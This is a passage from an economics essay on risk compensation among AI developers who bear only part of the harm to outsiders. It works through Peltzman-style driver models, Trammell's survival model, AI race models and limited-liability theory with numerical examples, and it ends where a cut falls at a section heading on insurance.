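A developer that bears only a tiny share of the harm to outsiders may still hold back considerably, because its restraint depends on sD₂, the absolute loss it expects from that harm, which can be large when D₂ is enormous. If D₁ stays at 0.4, D₂ rises to 400 and the developer bears a thousandth of D₂, its expected loss from harm to outsiders is again 0.4 per unit of speed. It therefore chooses a speed of 0.20, just like the developer in the table that bears all the harm. It also offsets safeguards in the same way.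 If a safeguard halves D₂, the developer doubles its speed, and the harm to outsiders stays at 80.

The rule that a low share means more risk and less offset therefore applies to developers that face the same D₂. It is little help in predicting whether a developer will be more careful with a possible catastrophe than with a minor nuisance. Bankruptcy also weakens restraint when the possible harm is catastrophic, because it caps what the developer can lose.

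### Harm to outsiders and the welfare of everyone

A safeguard that increases harm to outsiders may still be good for society. Society's payoff is the developer's payoff minus the part of outsiders' harm, D₂x, that the developer does not bear. When s = 1, the developer bears all of it, so its payoff is also society's. Halving both harms then raises that payoff from 0.02 to 0.18, even though D₂x rises from 0.08 to 0.12. The developer could have kept its old speed and enjoyed the extra safety, so it speeds up only because the gain exceeds all the added harm, including the harm to outsiders.

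Whether outsiders benefit from the safeguard depends on who receives the developer's payments. If the developer pays them full damages, they break even with or without the safeguard. If it pays the same amount in fines to the treasury, its incentives are identical, but the outsiders are not compensated for their injuries.

Below s = 1, the developer can gain by going faster while everyone else loses more than it gains. In the example with D₂ at 400 and a share of one thousandth, a safeguard that halves both harms raises the developer's payoff by 0.16 and outsiders' harm from 80 to 120. The safeguard therefore leaves society about 40 worse off.

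A small share does not always lead to this result. With the original numbers and s = 0.1, even the safeguard that protects only the developer increases total welfare, from −0.045 to 0.015, because the developer's gain from greater speed and safety exceeds the extra 0.08 of harm to outsiders. An economist who judged the safeguard by total welfare would approve of it, though the outsiders would have good reason to object.

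### How Peltzman and the textbooks model drivers

Peltzman's theory concerns a fall in D₁. In Robertson's summary, protecting a driver reduces the loss he expects from a crash, so he drives more intensely. In his study for the American Enterprise Institute, Peltzman likewise says that regulation lowers the real cost of an accident, which stimulates the offsetting response.

In LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, an online textbook chapter, the driver values driving intensity and dislikes accident risk. The link between them is

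driving intensity = safety features × accident risk

and in the worked example the driver maximizes intensity × (1 − accident risk). With safety features at 1, he chooses an accident risk of 50%, a figure that the textbook makes unrealistically high so that the graph is easy to read. Safety features then double. An engineer who assumes no change in driving expects the risk to fall to 25%. Instead, the driver doubles his intensity and the risk stays at 50%.

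The offset is full because of the chosen formula. Substituting the link into the driver's objective gives safety features × risk × (1 − risk). Safety features multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect which level of risk maximizes it. In consumer theory terms, safer cars give the driver more intensity for each unit of added risk, which encourages him to accept more risk. They also make him better off, so he takes some of the gain as lower risk. With this formula the two effects cancel exactly, but LibreTexts makes clear that real drivers may differ.

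Other driver models allow different degrees of compensation. In *overtaking and utility maximization modelling exercise*, the driver weighs travel costs and expected accident losses against the profit of arriving, and compensation can be partial or perfect. Hause uses a single parameter, the coefficient of diminishing returns, to measure how much of the benefit of a small extra safeguard people offset by taking less care. In his model, the people who take less care are the potential victims, so they don't put anyone else at risk.

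The textbook model also considers only the driver. It classes seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes together as "safety features", but they would affect a pedestrian differently. If brakes halve the chance of a crash at any given driving intensity and the driver doubles his intensity, the number of crashes stays the same and the pedestrian is no worse off. If a seat belt halves the driver's chance of injury in a crash and he responds in the same way, the number of crashes doubles, and so does the danger to the pedestrian. In both cases, the driver's response fully offsets his own safety gain.

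LibreTexts also repeats the economist Armen Alchian's proposal to mount a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart, which he predicted would greatly reduce tailgating. The spear does the opposite of a seat belt, since it raises D₁ and leaves D₂ unchanged. If D₁ rose from 0.4 to 0.9 for the developer with a 10% share, its speed would fall from 0.56 to 0.06 and outsiders' harm would fall to 0.024. Raising the danger to the person in charge protects bystanders even if that person is indifferent to them, because the person slows down to avoid being harmed.

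*The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (Traynor, 2003) is the closest published precursor to the distinction between kinds of safeguard. In its model, people always compensate for safety rules. Rules that reduce the user's typical loss in each accident, such as seat belt requirements, increase the harm to others, while rules that reduce the number of accidents, such as requirements for better brakes, decrease it.

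The table's results for halving D₁ alone agree with Traynor. His claim about preventing accidents corresponds roughly to halving both harms, and it holds for the developer with a small share but fails for the one that pays for everything. In this model, preventing accidents makes outsiders safer only if the developer was not holding back too much beforehand. Ordinary drivers may rarely hold back that much, but firms might when they consider a technology too dangerous to release.

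A safeguard can also protect both sides unequally. Traynor (1994), in *The Effects of Varying Safety Conditions on the External Costs of Driving*, studied changes in the driving environment, such as road conditions and weather. His estimates supported the hypothesis that safer conditions reduce the at-fault driver's losses more than other people's. Suppose a safeguard halves D₁ but cuts D₂ by only a quarter, to 0.3. With s = 0.1, the developer's speed rises to 0.77 and outsiders' harm to 0.231, slightly more than before the safeguard. D₂ would have to fall by about 27% to keep outsiders' harm unchanged.

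Peltzman now argues that any regulation causes some offsetting behaviour, because a rule stops people doing what they want without removing their reason for wanting it. This seems too strong for a safeguard that protects only outsiders. If the developer bears none of the harm to outsiders, halving that harm (D₂) doesn't change its payoff, so it keeps the same speed and outsiders get the full benefit. His reasoning applies better to a rule that is costly to obey, since a company might skimp on something else to recover the cost.

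### Sorting AI safeguards by whom they protect

A filter that stops a shop's chatbot from insulting customers or inventing refunds prevents complaints and cancelled contracts, so it mainly reduces D₁. The developer can then sell the underlying system to many more businesses. If fraudsters can also misuse that system to write convincing scam emails, wider release may lead to more scams, and the filter doesn't protect the people who receive them.

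Limits that stop a model from attacking outside computer systems mainly reduce D₂. A hospital that avoids an attack because of them, for example, is probably not a customer. Customers who want help testing their own defences may dislike the limits. A developer that expects little blame for attacks has little reason to speed up when it adds such limits, so most of the benefit should reach outsiders.

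Some safeguards protect both users and outsiders. A method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably could stop it from deleting its user's files or a stranger's. How outsiders fare then depends on how much the method protects each group and how cautious the developer was before adopting it.

Insurance protects only the developer's finances. If the premium doesn't depend on how carefully the developer behaves, insurance against claims by outsiders lowers s and acts like a cap on damages. A premium that rises with the developer's speed would restore some of the developer's restraint.

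Whom a safeguard protects depends on law and publicity as well as engineering. A filter against sexual images of real people protects outsiders, but it also protects the developer if the victims can sue or if a scandal would drive customers away. As s rises, a safeguard for outsiders becomes more valuable to the developer, who then has more reason to use the gain in safety to move faster.

The developer also has more reason to build the safeguard that halves D₁. With s = 0.1, halving D₁ raises the developer's payoff by 0.132, and halving D₂ raises it by 0.011. If both safeguards cost the same, the developer would get more than eleven times as much from halving D₁, which makes outsiders worse off. With s = 1, it would gain equally from either. A low internalized share keeps the offset small for safeguards that protect outsiders, but the developer may never install them.

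### What the model leaves out

The developer in the model knows exactly how dangerous its system is. Suppose instead that the developer with the 10% share believes a safeguard has halved both harms when it has done nothing. The developer raises its speed to 0.78, and the harm to outsiders increases from 0.224 to 0.312. If the safeguard did halve both harms but the developer didn't notice, the harm to outsiders would fall to 0.112, with no offset.

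Developers also take time to adjust. If a safeguard that halves both harms arrives just after a release, speed stays at 0.56 until the next decision. Outsiders' harm is 0.112 in the meantime and later settles at 0.156. A researcher who checked too soon would see no compensation and might wrongly conclude that none would occur. If releases are far apart, outsiders could still gain a good deal before developers adjust.

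The model also assumes that only the developer benefits from its speed. Outsiders might also gain, from cheaper medicines or new scientific knowledge that the developer cannot charge for. If this benefit were worth 0.36 per unit of speed, the developer that bears a tenth of outsiders' harm would be going at exactly the best speed for society. The developer that bears all of that harm would be going much too slowly, and some of what looks like harmful offsetting would be an improvement. If the benefit were smaller than 0.36, the developer that bears a tenth of the harm would still be going too fast.

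Finally, the model assumes that the developer has no rivals. Suppose competition makes each unit of speed worth an extra 0.2 to the developer, because it would lose customers if it fell behind. With s = 0.1 and no safeguard, it would choose a speed of 0.76 instead of 0.56, the same increase that halving D₁ would produce. A safeguard that leads one company to go faster could therefore pressure others to speed up too, including those that never adopted it.

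## Models of AI developers that bear only part of the harm

In the worked model with D₁, D₂ and s, harm is a cost that grows steadily with speed. A catastrophe, by contrast, either happens or doesn't, and if it happens the developer also loses everything it hoped to gain. Philip Trammell's 2024 notes on risk compensation contain a model of this case with one developer making one decision.

### Trammell's model of a single developer

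C stands for capabilities, Trammell's index of power and deployment. S is the amount of safety work that people outside the company have already done. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is

e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain when C is zero and becomes less likely as C rises, but it falls more slowly if S is large. The developer's utility is C + k if the world survives and zero if it doesn't, so the developer chooses the C that maximizes

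e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The constant k measures how much the developer prefers going without the AI to being wiped out in the catastrophe. If k is zero, the developer thinks the two are equally bad. If k is 1, the developer values the difference between them as much as one unit of capabilities.

For each small addition to C, the developer's utility given survival grows in proportion to 1/(C + k), and its chance of survival shrinks in proportion to 1/S. It keeps adding capabilities until the two are equal, which gives

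C = S − k

or zero if S is less than k. When k is zero, C equals S, and survival is e^(−1), or 0.37, however much safety work anyone does. If S doubles, the developer doubles C, and the offset is 100%.

When k is 1, more safety work lowers the probability of survival. If S rises from 2 to 4, the developer raises C from 1 to 3, and the probability of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. The developer doubles C + k when S doubles, and because k is fixed, C more than doubles. At S = 1 or below, this developer builds nothing and survival is certain. Trammell compares this to aviation, where nobody would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, and so there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

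In this version of the model, safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, which would mean the developer prefers a catastrophe to life without AI.

A reader of the notes objected that some useful AI systems pose no risk of catastrophe, whereas in the model even a tiny C carries some. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still certain to be safe. He also tried a survival curve that starts flat, 1 − C²/S, and again found a full offset when k is zero, with the probability of survival staying at two thirds regardless of S.

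With either curve, more safety work lets the developer have more capabilities at the same risk, so it acts like a cut in the price of capabilities. Some safety work may not have this effect. Trammell suggests looking for work that makes a medium-capability system safer if the developer was going to release it anyway, but doesn't make a more powerful system safer if the developer was holding it back out of fear.

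### A ceiling on capabilities and a smaller k

In the model so far, the developer can always gain more by raising C. Trammell considers this unrealistic because more capable systems cost more to build and run, and at some point the extra cost outweighs the gain even if there is no danger. The table therefore caps C at 3 and compares two values of k.

| Safety work (S) | C chosen (k = 1) | Survival | C chosen (k = 0.2) | Survival |
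|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.69 |

Once the developer reaches the ceiling, it cannot respond to further safety work, so survival rises to 0.69 at S = 8. Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical, with safety work first lowering survival and later raising it. He adds that a sharp ceiling is a simplification. In practice, the gains from capabilities would probably shrink gradually, leaving the developer slightly below its maximum with a little room to compensate.

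The two values of k can represent the public and a developer that bears only part of the harm. Suppose a catastrophe would harm each of them equally, but a unit of capabilities is worth five times as much to the developer because it also collects the profits. Since k is the loss from a catastrophe divided by the value of a unit of capabilities, the public's k is 1 and the developer's is 0.2. At S = 2, the public would want C = 1, but the developer would choose C = 1.8. A developer that expected to lose less than the public in a catastrophe would also have a lower k.

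Increasing S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 0.41 to 0.47 for the developer with the low k. If that developer had kept C at 1.8, survival would have risen to 0.64, so the offset is 72%. For a developer with the public's k, the offset is 178%. As in the worked model, the less cautious developer is more dangerous at S = 2 but offsets less of the safety gain.

The ceiling accounts for only about a third of the difference between the two offsets. Without it, the less cautious developer would choose C = 3.8 at S = 4, and its offset would be 109%. That is still well below 178%, because this developer would roughly double its C while the more cautious one triples its own. The ceiling does determine whether safety work eventually helps. Until the less cautious developer reaches it, at S = 3.2, safety work backfires for this developer too, and survival dips to 0.39. Predicting whether a modest safety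 advance would help therefore requires knowing how close a developer is to its ceiling, as well as how small its stake in the harm is.

### Whether developers are holding back

One reader of Trammell's notes worried that people would assume his result obviously applied to AI. The reader saw no "meaningful restraint" among developers at the time and thought it plausible that there never would be any, so safety work would simply reduce the risk. Trammell largely agreed about the present, and edited his introduction to say that it wasn't obvious whether compensation mattered much for AI. But he thought there was a good chance that this would change if developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits at a large risk.

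There are signs that developers have begun holding systems back because of danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. If so, a safety advance could now undo more restraint than it could have in 2024.

The same reader argued that much safety research would be valuable even then. If developers disagree about the danger, the one that worries least may press ahead alone. Research that gives them all a similar picture of the risk makes this less likely. Trammell accepted that work of this kind, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, might not cause compensation the way making a system safer does. It could also make a developer that had underestimated the danger more cautious.

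Another reader questioned whether developers and safety researchers want different things. This reader wrote that many people in both groups see huge benefits in safe advanced AI, that the groups would be hard to tell apart by how they value different combinations of capabilities and safety, and that they differ mainly in how much risk they think there is. Trammell was not convinced, because he would expect someone who cares mostly about people alive today to be more likely to work on capabilities, and someone who gives great weight to future generations to be more likely to work on safety. But he agreed that differences in beliefs about risk could well matter more.

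A developer's mistaken belief about safety can increase the risk without changing the offset. Trammell considers a developer that always overestimates the existing safety work by a factor of two, and so chooses C = 2S − k. When k is zero, the probability of survival is only 0.14 at every level of S, so the offset is still 100%. The offset grows if the developer overestimates how much a particular advance has improved safety, and shrinks if it underestimates this.

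### Competition and the performance boundary

Trammell's developer has no rivals. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model in which firms compete to build a risky technology. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, introduces it with an imagined puzzle. Safety researchers find a way to align many AI systems (make them act according to human values) with little loss of performance. They tell every company and government about it, but several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

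In the model, a curve shows the highest performance each firm can reach at each level of safety. A firm that accepts more risk can expect to build a more capable system if it avoids disaster. The safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so firms can reach the same performance more safely. But it also lets them build systems that would previously have been too dangerous, and each firm has a reason to do so before its rivals do. Competition can therefore cancel the whole safety gain.

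This compensation stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Firms that care little about safety may already be at this boundary. If so, they can't respond to a safety advance by raising performance, so the advance reduces risk. More cautious firms are further from the boundary and can still raise performance, so small advances may not improve overall safety until alignment becomes cheap enough to bring these firms to the boundary. Safety research may therefore help most when firms care little about safety.

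The boundary has the same role as the ceiling in Trammell's model, and it may move. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety advance could encourage researchers to develop technologies that push the boundary outwards, which would allow some compensation after all. In Trammell's model, suppose doubling S from 4 to 8 also doubled the ceiling on C from 3 to 6. A developer with k = 1 would raise C to the new ceiling, and survival would stay at 0.47 instead of rising to 0.69.

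Modeling Cooperation and Trammell disagree about how easily safety work can backfire. The group's model produces an offset above 100% only if the safety improvement applies at all levels of performance and a particular formula determines who wins, which the group thinks is highly unlikely in practice. Trammell gets the same result without a race, but he too makes the questionable assumption that safety work helps at every level of capabilities. For example, a method for checking a chatbot's answers may not help with a system that runs a power station, in which case improving the chatbot would give a developer little reason to release the power station system.

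### Externalities, regulation and the size of the offset

Modeling Cooperation also names externalities and the absence of regulation as factors that make new technologies more susceptible to risk compensation. The point about externalities seems to conflict with the models discussed so far. An externality means that the developer bears only a small share of the harm, and in those models a small share usually reduces the offset.

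The conflict is partly resolved if externalities increase the harm that compensation does rather than the amount of compensation. The group is discussing "worrisome" compensation, and, as in the worked model, a developer that bears little of the harm can gain from extra speed even when the harm to other people far exceeds that gain.

A developer's response to a safeguard also depends on why it was being cautious. Like the test pilot in the worked model, a company that does not care about its neighbours may still be cautious because an accident would destroy its own laboratory. A safeguard against accidents would then encourage it to run more experiments. The company compensates because the safeguard reduces the danger to its laboratory, and the externality is the risk that the extra experiments impose on its neighbours.

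A lack of regulation increases risk compensation if the missing rule is a cap on capabilities, but may reduce it if the missing rule makes developers pay for harm. If the law held C at 1, a developer with k = 1 could not respond to a doubling of S from 2 to 4, and survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78 instead of falling to 0.47. Trammell suggests pairing safety work with such a cap. If liability raised a developer's k from 0.2 to 1, survival at S = 2 would improve from 0.41 to 0.61, but the developer would then offset more of the next safety gain.

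In a race, the developer's stake in the harm may not affect the offset at all. Suppose n identical firms each choose a level of capabilities, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total. The winner gets 1, the losers get nothing, and a disaster costs every firm d. If survival depends on total capabilities as in Trammell's formula, it works out at

e^(−(n − 1)/(1 + nd)).

S has dropped out, so the firms fully offset safety work whatever the value of d, which affects only how much risk they run. With two firms, the probability of survival is 0.37 if each loses only the prize in a disaster (d = 0) and 0.72 if each also loses as much as the prize is worth (d = 1). With four firms and d = 1, it is 0.55. This example has no ceiling. If it had one, firms with a small d would reach it first, and further safety work would then help.

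A small stake therefore means a small offset only if developers get close to some limit, or value capabilities for more than the chance to beat a rival. In all of these examples, a small stake still means more risk, except where developers are already at the limit.

### Models of release, adoption and racing

Economists have also built models that specify who bears the harm from AI. They mostly study how much risk firms take rather than how firms respond to a safeguard, but some of their results apply to both questions.

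Guerreiro and colleagues specify most explicitly how much of the harm the developer bears. Their model has one developer and N households. Each additional user of the AI causes some expected harm to every household, for example by polarizing politics. The developer suffers either none of this harm or as much as a single household. It sells to a user whenever the price that user will pay exceeds the harm the developer expects to suffer as a result, whereas the socially optimal decision would also count the harm to all the households.

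A developer can be willing to impose far more harm per user than is worthwhile for society. Suppose there are a million households and each user will pay £100 for the system. A developer that suffers as much as one household will release the system to everyone as long as each user costs it less than £100. The release is worthwhile for society only if each user costs each household less than about a hundredth of a penny. Between these limits, the developer releases a system that does more harm than good. A developer that suffers none of the harm will release any system that people will pay for.

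When the expected harm to itself exceeds the price, the developer in this model tests the system on a limited group before deciding on a full release. Only in this case could a safeguard backfire badly. If the safeguard cut the developer's own expected harm from £150 per user to £75, the developer would skip the limited test and release the system to everyone. Each user would do half as much harm, but there could be many times more users. A developer that bears none of the harm would release the system to everyone with or without the safeguard, so the safeguard would halve the harm.

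Charging developers for the damage would give them the right incentives if they and the regulator agreed about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the regulator, so even a fully liable developer releases too much because it doesn't expect to have to pay. If Trammell's reader is right that the real disagreement is about beliefs, liability alone would leave much of that disagreement in place. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a regulator that can require limited tests and then approve or refuse a full release. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also let the developer choose how novel its system was, and testing and approval didn't guarantee the best choice because the developer could still choose too much or too little novelty.

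*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models firms that adopt AI across many sectors. In the model, society learns about the dangers over time, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Firms that don't account for all the social damage adopt the technology inefficiently. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that they have an incentive to move too quickly because they bear only some of the harm. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough.

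*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects the risk of doom. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Firms divide limited resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of being first. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share of those resources goes into speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

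Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model. Below the critical number of firms, the extra resources may go partly into safety and lower the risk of doom, but above it they raise the risk. A discovery that makes safety cheaper also frees resources for speed or safety, so how firms use it may depend on the number of rivals.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a similar choice when firms have to buy computing power. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms every firm, including those that did not cause it. If safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely, and raising the price for every firm improves safety. If safety is easy to maintain as performance rises, a higher price reduces it.

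Subsidizing one firm can have the opposite effect from making computing cheaper for all. A small subsidy may reduce safety by intensifying the race, but a large enough one makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely because it puts the firm so far ahead that it can focus on safety. This works only if a disaster would harm the firm and the prize for winning is fixed. If better performance always earned more, the firm might spend the subsidy on performance instead.

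The effect of subsidizing a firm also depends on how hard the firm thinks safety is to achieve. If it thinks safety is much harder than its rivals do, the subsidy typically improves overall safety, but if it is only somewhat more worried than they are, the subsidy often reduces overall safety. Jensen and colleagues found these results by computing equilibria for chosen parameter values, so the results show only what can happen in such a race.

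### Developers who would die too

The people who run AI companies would die along with everyone else in a human extinction, so they may already have enough incentive to be careful.

How much risk a person would accept depends on what they get in return. The economist Charles Jones studied this tradeoff in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). According to Currie's student thesis on AI races, the paper examines how a benevolent planner would weigh extra growth against existential risk. As an invented example for one person, suppose life at today's income is worth 6 units of well-being, death is worth zero, and AI will either multiply income by ten or kill everyone.

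If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, about 0.7 units, a tenfold income raises the total from 6 to 8.3. The person would then accept up to a 28% chance of death to get it, because a 72% chance of 8.3 is worth the same as a certain 6. If each doubling instead adds less than the last, and even unlimited wealth could add only one unit, a tenfold income raises the total to 6.9, and the most risk the person would accept falls to 13%. Even someone who fears death and values money modestly could therefore accept a risk that many people would find appalling.

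A planner who weighed everyone equally would make the same choice as this person if everyone got the tenfold income. If only the developer gets it, the developer still accepts a 13% risk of death, but everyone else faces the same risk with nothing to gain. Among eight billion people, the expected loss is about a billion lives. The developer has fully counted the risk to its own life but ignored the risk to everyone else's. This is also why Trammell's k can be 0.2 for the developer and 1 for the public even when both would lose the same thing.

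A developer who weighs only their own death also ignores that extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. How much this should count is morally disputed, but giving it any weight widens the gap between the private and social loss. Fear of extinction also gives the developer no reason to prevent smaller disasters. An AI system that shut down a distant country's hospitals could kill thousands of people without endangering anyone at the company that built it.

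Rivals weaken the deterrent further if a developer can't remove the danger by abandoning its project. In Trammell's model, a developer that builds nothing is certain to survive, but in a race, a competitor may build the system instead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that an influential 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives every firm a payoff of zero in a disaster. If a firm also values a rival's safe victory at zero, it can lose only its own chance of winning in a disaster. This resembles Trammell's case of k = 0, even though the firm would suffer in the disaster like everyone else.

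*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and concludes that rivals will race however large the shared catastrophe is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is less pessimistic. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is high enough, the firms keep pace with safety research out of self-interest. If the risk is low, they race, and in between either outcome is possible.

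The disagreement is over whether one firm's restraint can change the outcome. If a firm has only one chance to deploy first, holding back may only let a rival win. If the firms can watch each other and adjust, one firm's pause may lead its rival to pause too, since the rival also wants to avoid disaster.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only harm from a disaster that the two AI firms count is the loss of their own future profits. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. Racing together would then be more profitable than pacing together as long as the risk of disaster stayed below 10% a year, however many other people the disaster would hurt. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

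Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive in this model. If it let the firms' profits grow by 15% a year without any danger, racing together would pay only if the risk was below 5%. The firms would still turn every advance in safety into more capabilities, but outsiders would be no worse off, because the firms would never go beyond the point where the danger begins. This relies on everyone knowing where that point is and on the firms seeing each other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until deployment, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival could react.

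## Limited liability and moral hazard in theory and in studies of firms

Models of AI races usually treat a developer's loss from a disaster as fixed. For harm to outsiders, that loss depends largely on what a court could make the developer pay, and no company can pay more than it has. Economists have studied this limit since the 1980s, mostly with power stations, ships and chemical plants in mind, and several natural experiments show how firms behave when it changes.

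### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person can lose only $30,000, so he treats the accident like one that does $30,000 of harm. A firm with assets A that could cause a harm L likewise takes care as if the harm were the smaller of A and L.

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and cuts the chance of a loss of 10,000 from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces the expected loss by 50, so a firm that could pay for the whole loss would buy it. A firm with assets of 500 would not, because the precaution reduces its own expected payment by only 2.5. The precaution pays for itself only if the firm has assets of at least 2,000, a fifth of the possible loss.

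The firm may also take on activities that it should avoid. Suppose an activity earns 20. Society loses by it even with the precaution, because the precaution costs 10 and still leaves an expected harm of 50. The firm with assets of 500 skips the precaution and expects to pay 5 in damages, for an expected profit of 15.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Shavell and Summers (1983, *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*) both found that negligence reduces the problem, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable. In the example, the precaution would lower the expected payment of a firm with assets of 1,500 by only 7.5 under strict liability. Under negligence, it removes the whole expected payment of 15, so the firm buys it.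 The firm with assets of 500 still declines, because its expected payment is only 5 and the precaution costs 10.

Under the negligence rule, a firm that has adopted the safeguard the court requires pays nothing for the harm it still causes. Liability then gives the firm no reason to limit how much of the activity it does, a drawback that matters for risk compensation.

### When a safeguard encourages a firm to expand

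A cap on what a firm can lose also affects how it responds to a safeguard that someone else provides. Suppose a business group has ten possible projects, which would earn 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. It puts each project in a separate company with assets of 500, and each project has a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost outsiders 10,000. The group expects to lose 5 on each project (1% of 500), so it undertakes the five that would earn more. If it were liable for the full 10,000, it would expect to lose 100 on each and would undertake none.

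| Safeguard | Group's expected loss per project | Projects undertaken | Outsiders' expected harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 500 | – |
| Halves the size of a disaster | 5 | 5 | 250 | 0% |
| Halves the chance of a disaster | 2.5 | 8 | 400 | 60% |
| Cuts the size of a disaster to 300 | 3 | 7 | 21 | 1% |

If the group did not respond, halving the size of a disaster and halving the chance of one would be equally good for outsiders. But a company with assets of 500 goes bankrupt whether the disaster costs 5,000 or 10,000, so halving the size saves the group nothing and gives it no reason to expand. Halving the chance reduces the group's expected losses, which makes three more projects worthwhile.

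The last row shows that a safeguard can also reduce the group's expected loss by making the disaster small enough for the company to pay for. The group then takes on more projects, but outsiders lose very little from them because each disaster is so small.

In the worked model with D₁ and D₂, the developer paid a fixed share s of the harm to outsiders. Here the share depends on the size of the disaster. It starts at 5%, because the company would pay 500 out of 10,000. Halving the size of the disaster raises the share to 10%, so the expected loss that makes the group hold back, sD₂, doesn't change. Halving the chance of the disaster leaves the share at 5%, so sD₂ is halved.

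A firm can also bear only a small share of the harm it causes because victims rarely trace the harm to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2008), in *Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment-Proof Injurers*, show that such a proportional cut in liability has different effects from a cap. Suppose the group could pay for all the harm, but victims identified it after only one disaster in twenty. It would again expect to lose 5 per project and would undertake five projects. Halving the size of each disaster would now halve that loss, so the group would undertake eight projects, and the offset would be 60% instead of zero.

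A developer usually bears a roughly fixed proportion of diffuse harm, while its loss from a catastrophe is more like a capped amount. A developer that bears 5% of each could therefore expand after a safeguard that makes diffuse harm milder, but not after one that makes a catastrophe smaller, because its own loss would stay at the cap.

The contrast would be less sharp in practice, because disasters vary in size. If half of them cost 400 and the rest 20,000, a safeguard that halved both costs would save the firm money on the small ones. A smaller disaster may also bring milder punishment or drive away fewer customers.

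### Preventing accidents and limiting the damage

Whether a firm would buy a precaution for itself also depends on what the precaution does. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, compare precautions that make an accident less likely, precautions that reduce the harm it does, and combinations of the two. They begin by assuming strict liability, and they assume that money spent on precautions does not reduce what is left to compensate the victims.

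When precautions only make accidents less likely, a firm that might be unable to pay for the harm always takes too little care, and the poorer it is, the less care it takes. When precautions only limit the damage, the firm takes either the right amount of care or none. If it keeps the possible harm within its means, it would have to pay for all of it, so it has the right incentives. Otherwise an accident would take everything it has anyway, so it gains nothing by spending money to limit the damage.

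For instance, suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 1%, and a containment wall that costs 10 would reduce the harm from 10,000 to 2,000. The wall would cut expected harm by 80. A firm with assets of 2,500 could pay for the smaller accident, but it still won't build the wall, because its total expected cost would be 30 with the wall (10 for the wall and 20 in expected liability) and only 25 without it. Building the wall is worthwhile for the firm only if the firm has assets of at least 3,000. Their general condition is that assets must be at least the harm that would remain with the precaution, plus the precaution's cost divided by the chance of an accident.

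Some precautions make an accident both less likely and less severe, as when a motorist slows down. With precautions of this kind, a firm takes either the right amount of care or too little.

A firm that can buy accident prevention and harm reduction separately may spend heavily on the first and nothing on the second. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a ship, where navigation equipment prevents wrecks and lifeboats save lives after one. Suppose a wreck would cause harm of 600 with lifeboats and 5,000 without them, but the owner can lose no more than his assets of 1,000. If the chance of a wreck is 1% and lifeboats cost 10, buying them reduces his expected loss by only 4, so he does without. He then stands to lose 1,000 in a wreck instead of 600, which gives him more reason to prevent one, and he may spend more on navigation than would be sensible on a ship with lifeboats. Heavy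 spending on prevention is therefore poor evidence that a firm has prepared for the accidents it fails to prevent.

Higher damages don't reliably solve this problem. They can help when precautions only make accidents less likely, because the extra a firm pays for small accidents makes up for what it can't pay for large ones. But they also make it more expensive to stay solvent. A firm with assets of 3,500 would build the containment wall under ordinary damages. If courts awarded one and a half times the harm, the firm would not build it, because its expected cost would rise to 40 with the wall and remain 35 without it. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest conclude that the negligence rule works better in all four of their models.

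They study which precautions a firm buys, not how it responds to one it has been given. Together with the example of the ten projects, their results suggest that safeguards that limit the size of a disaster are good candidates for public funding or regulation. A firm whose possible harms far exceed its assets has no financial reason to buy these safeguards, or to offset them once they are in place.

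### Insurance and the insurer's view of conduct

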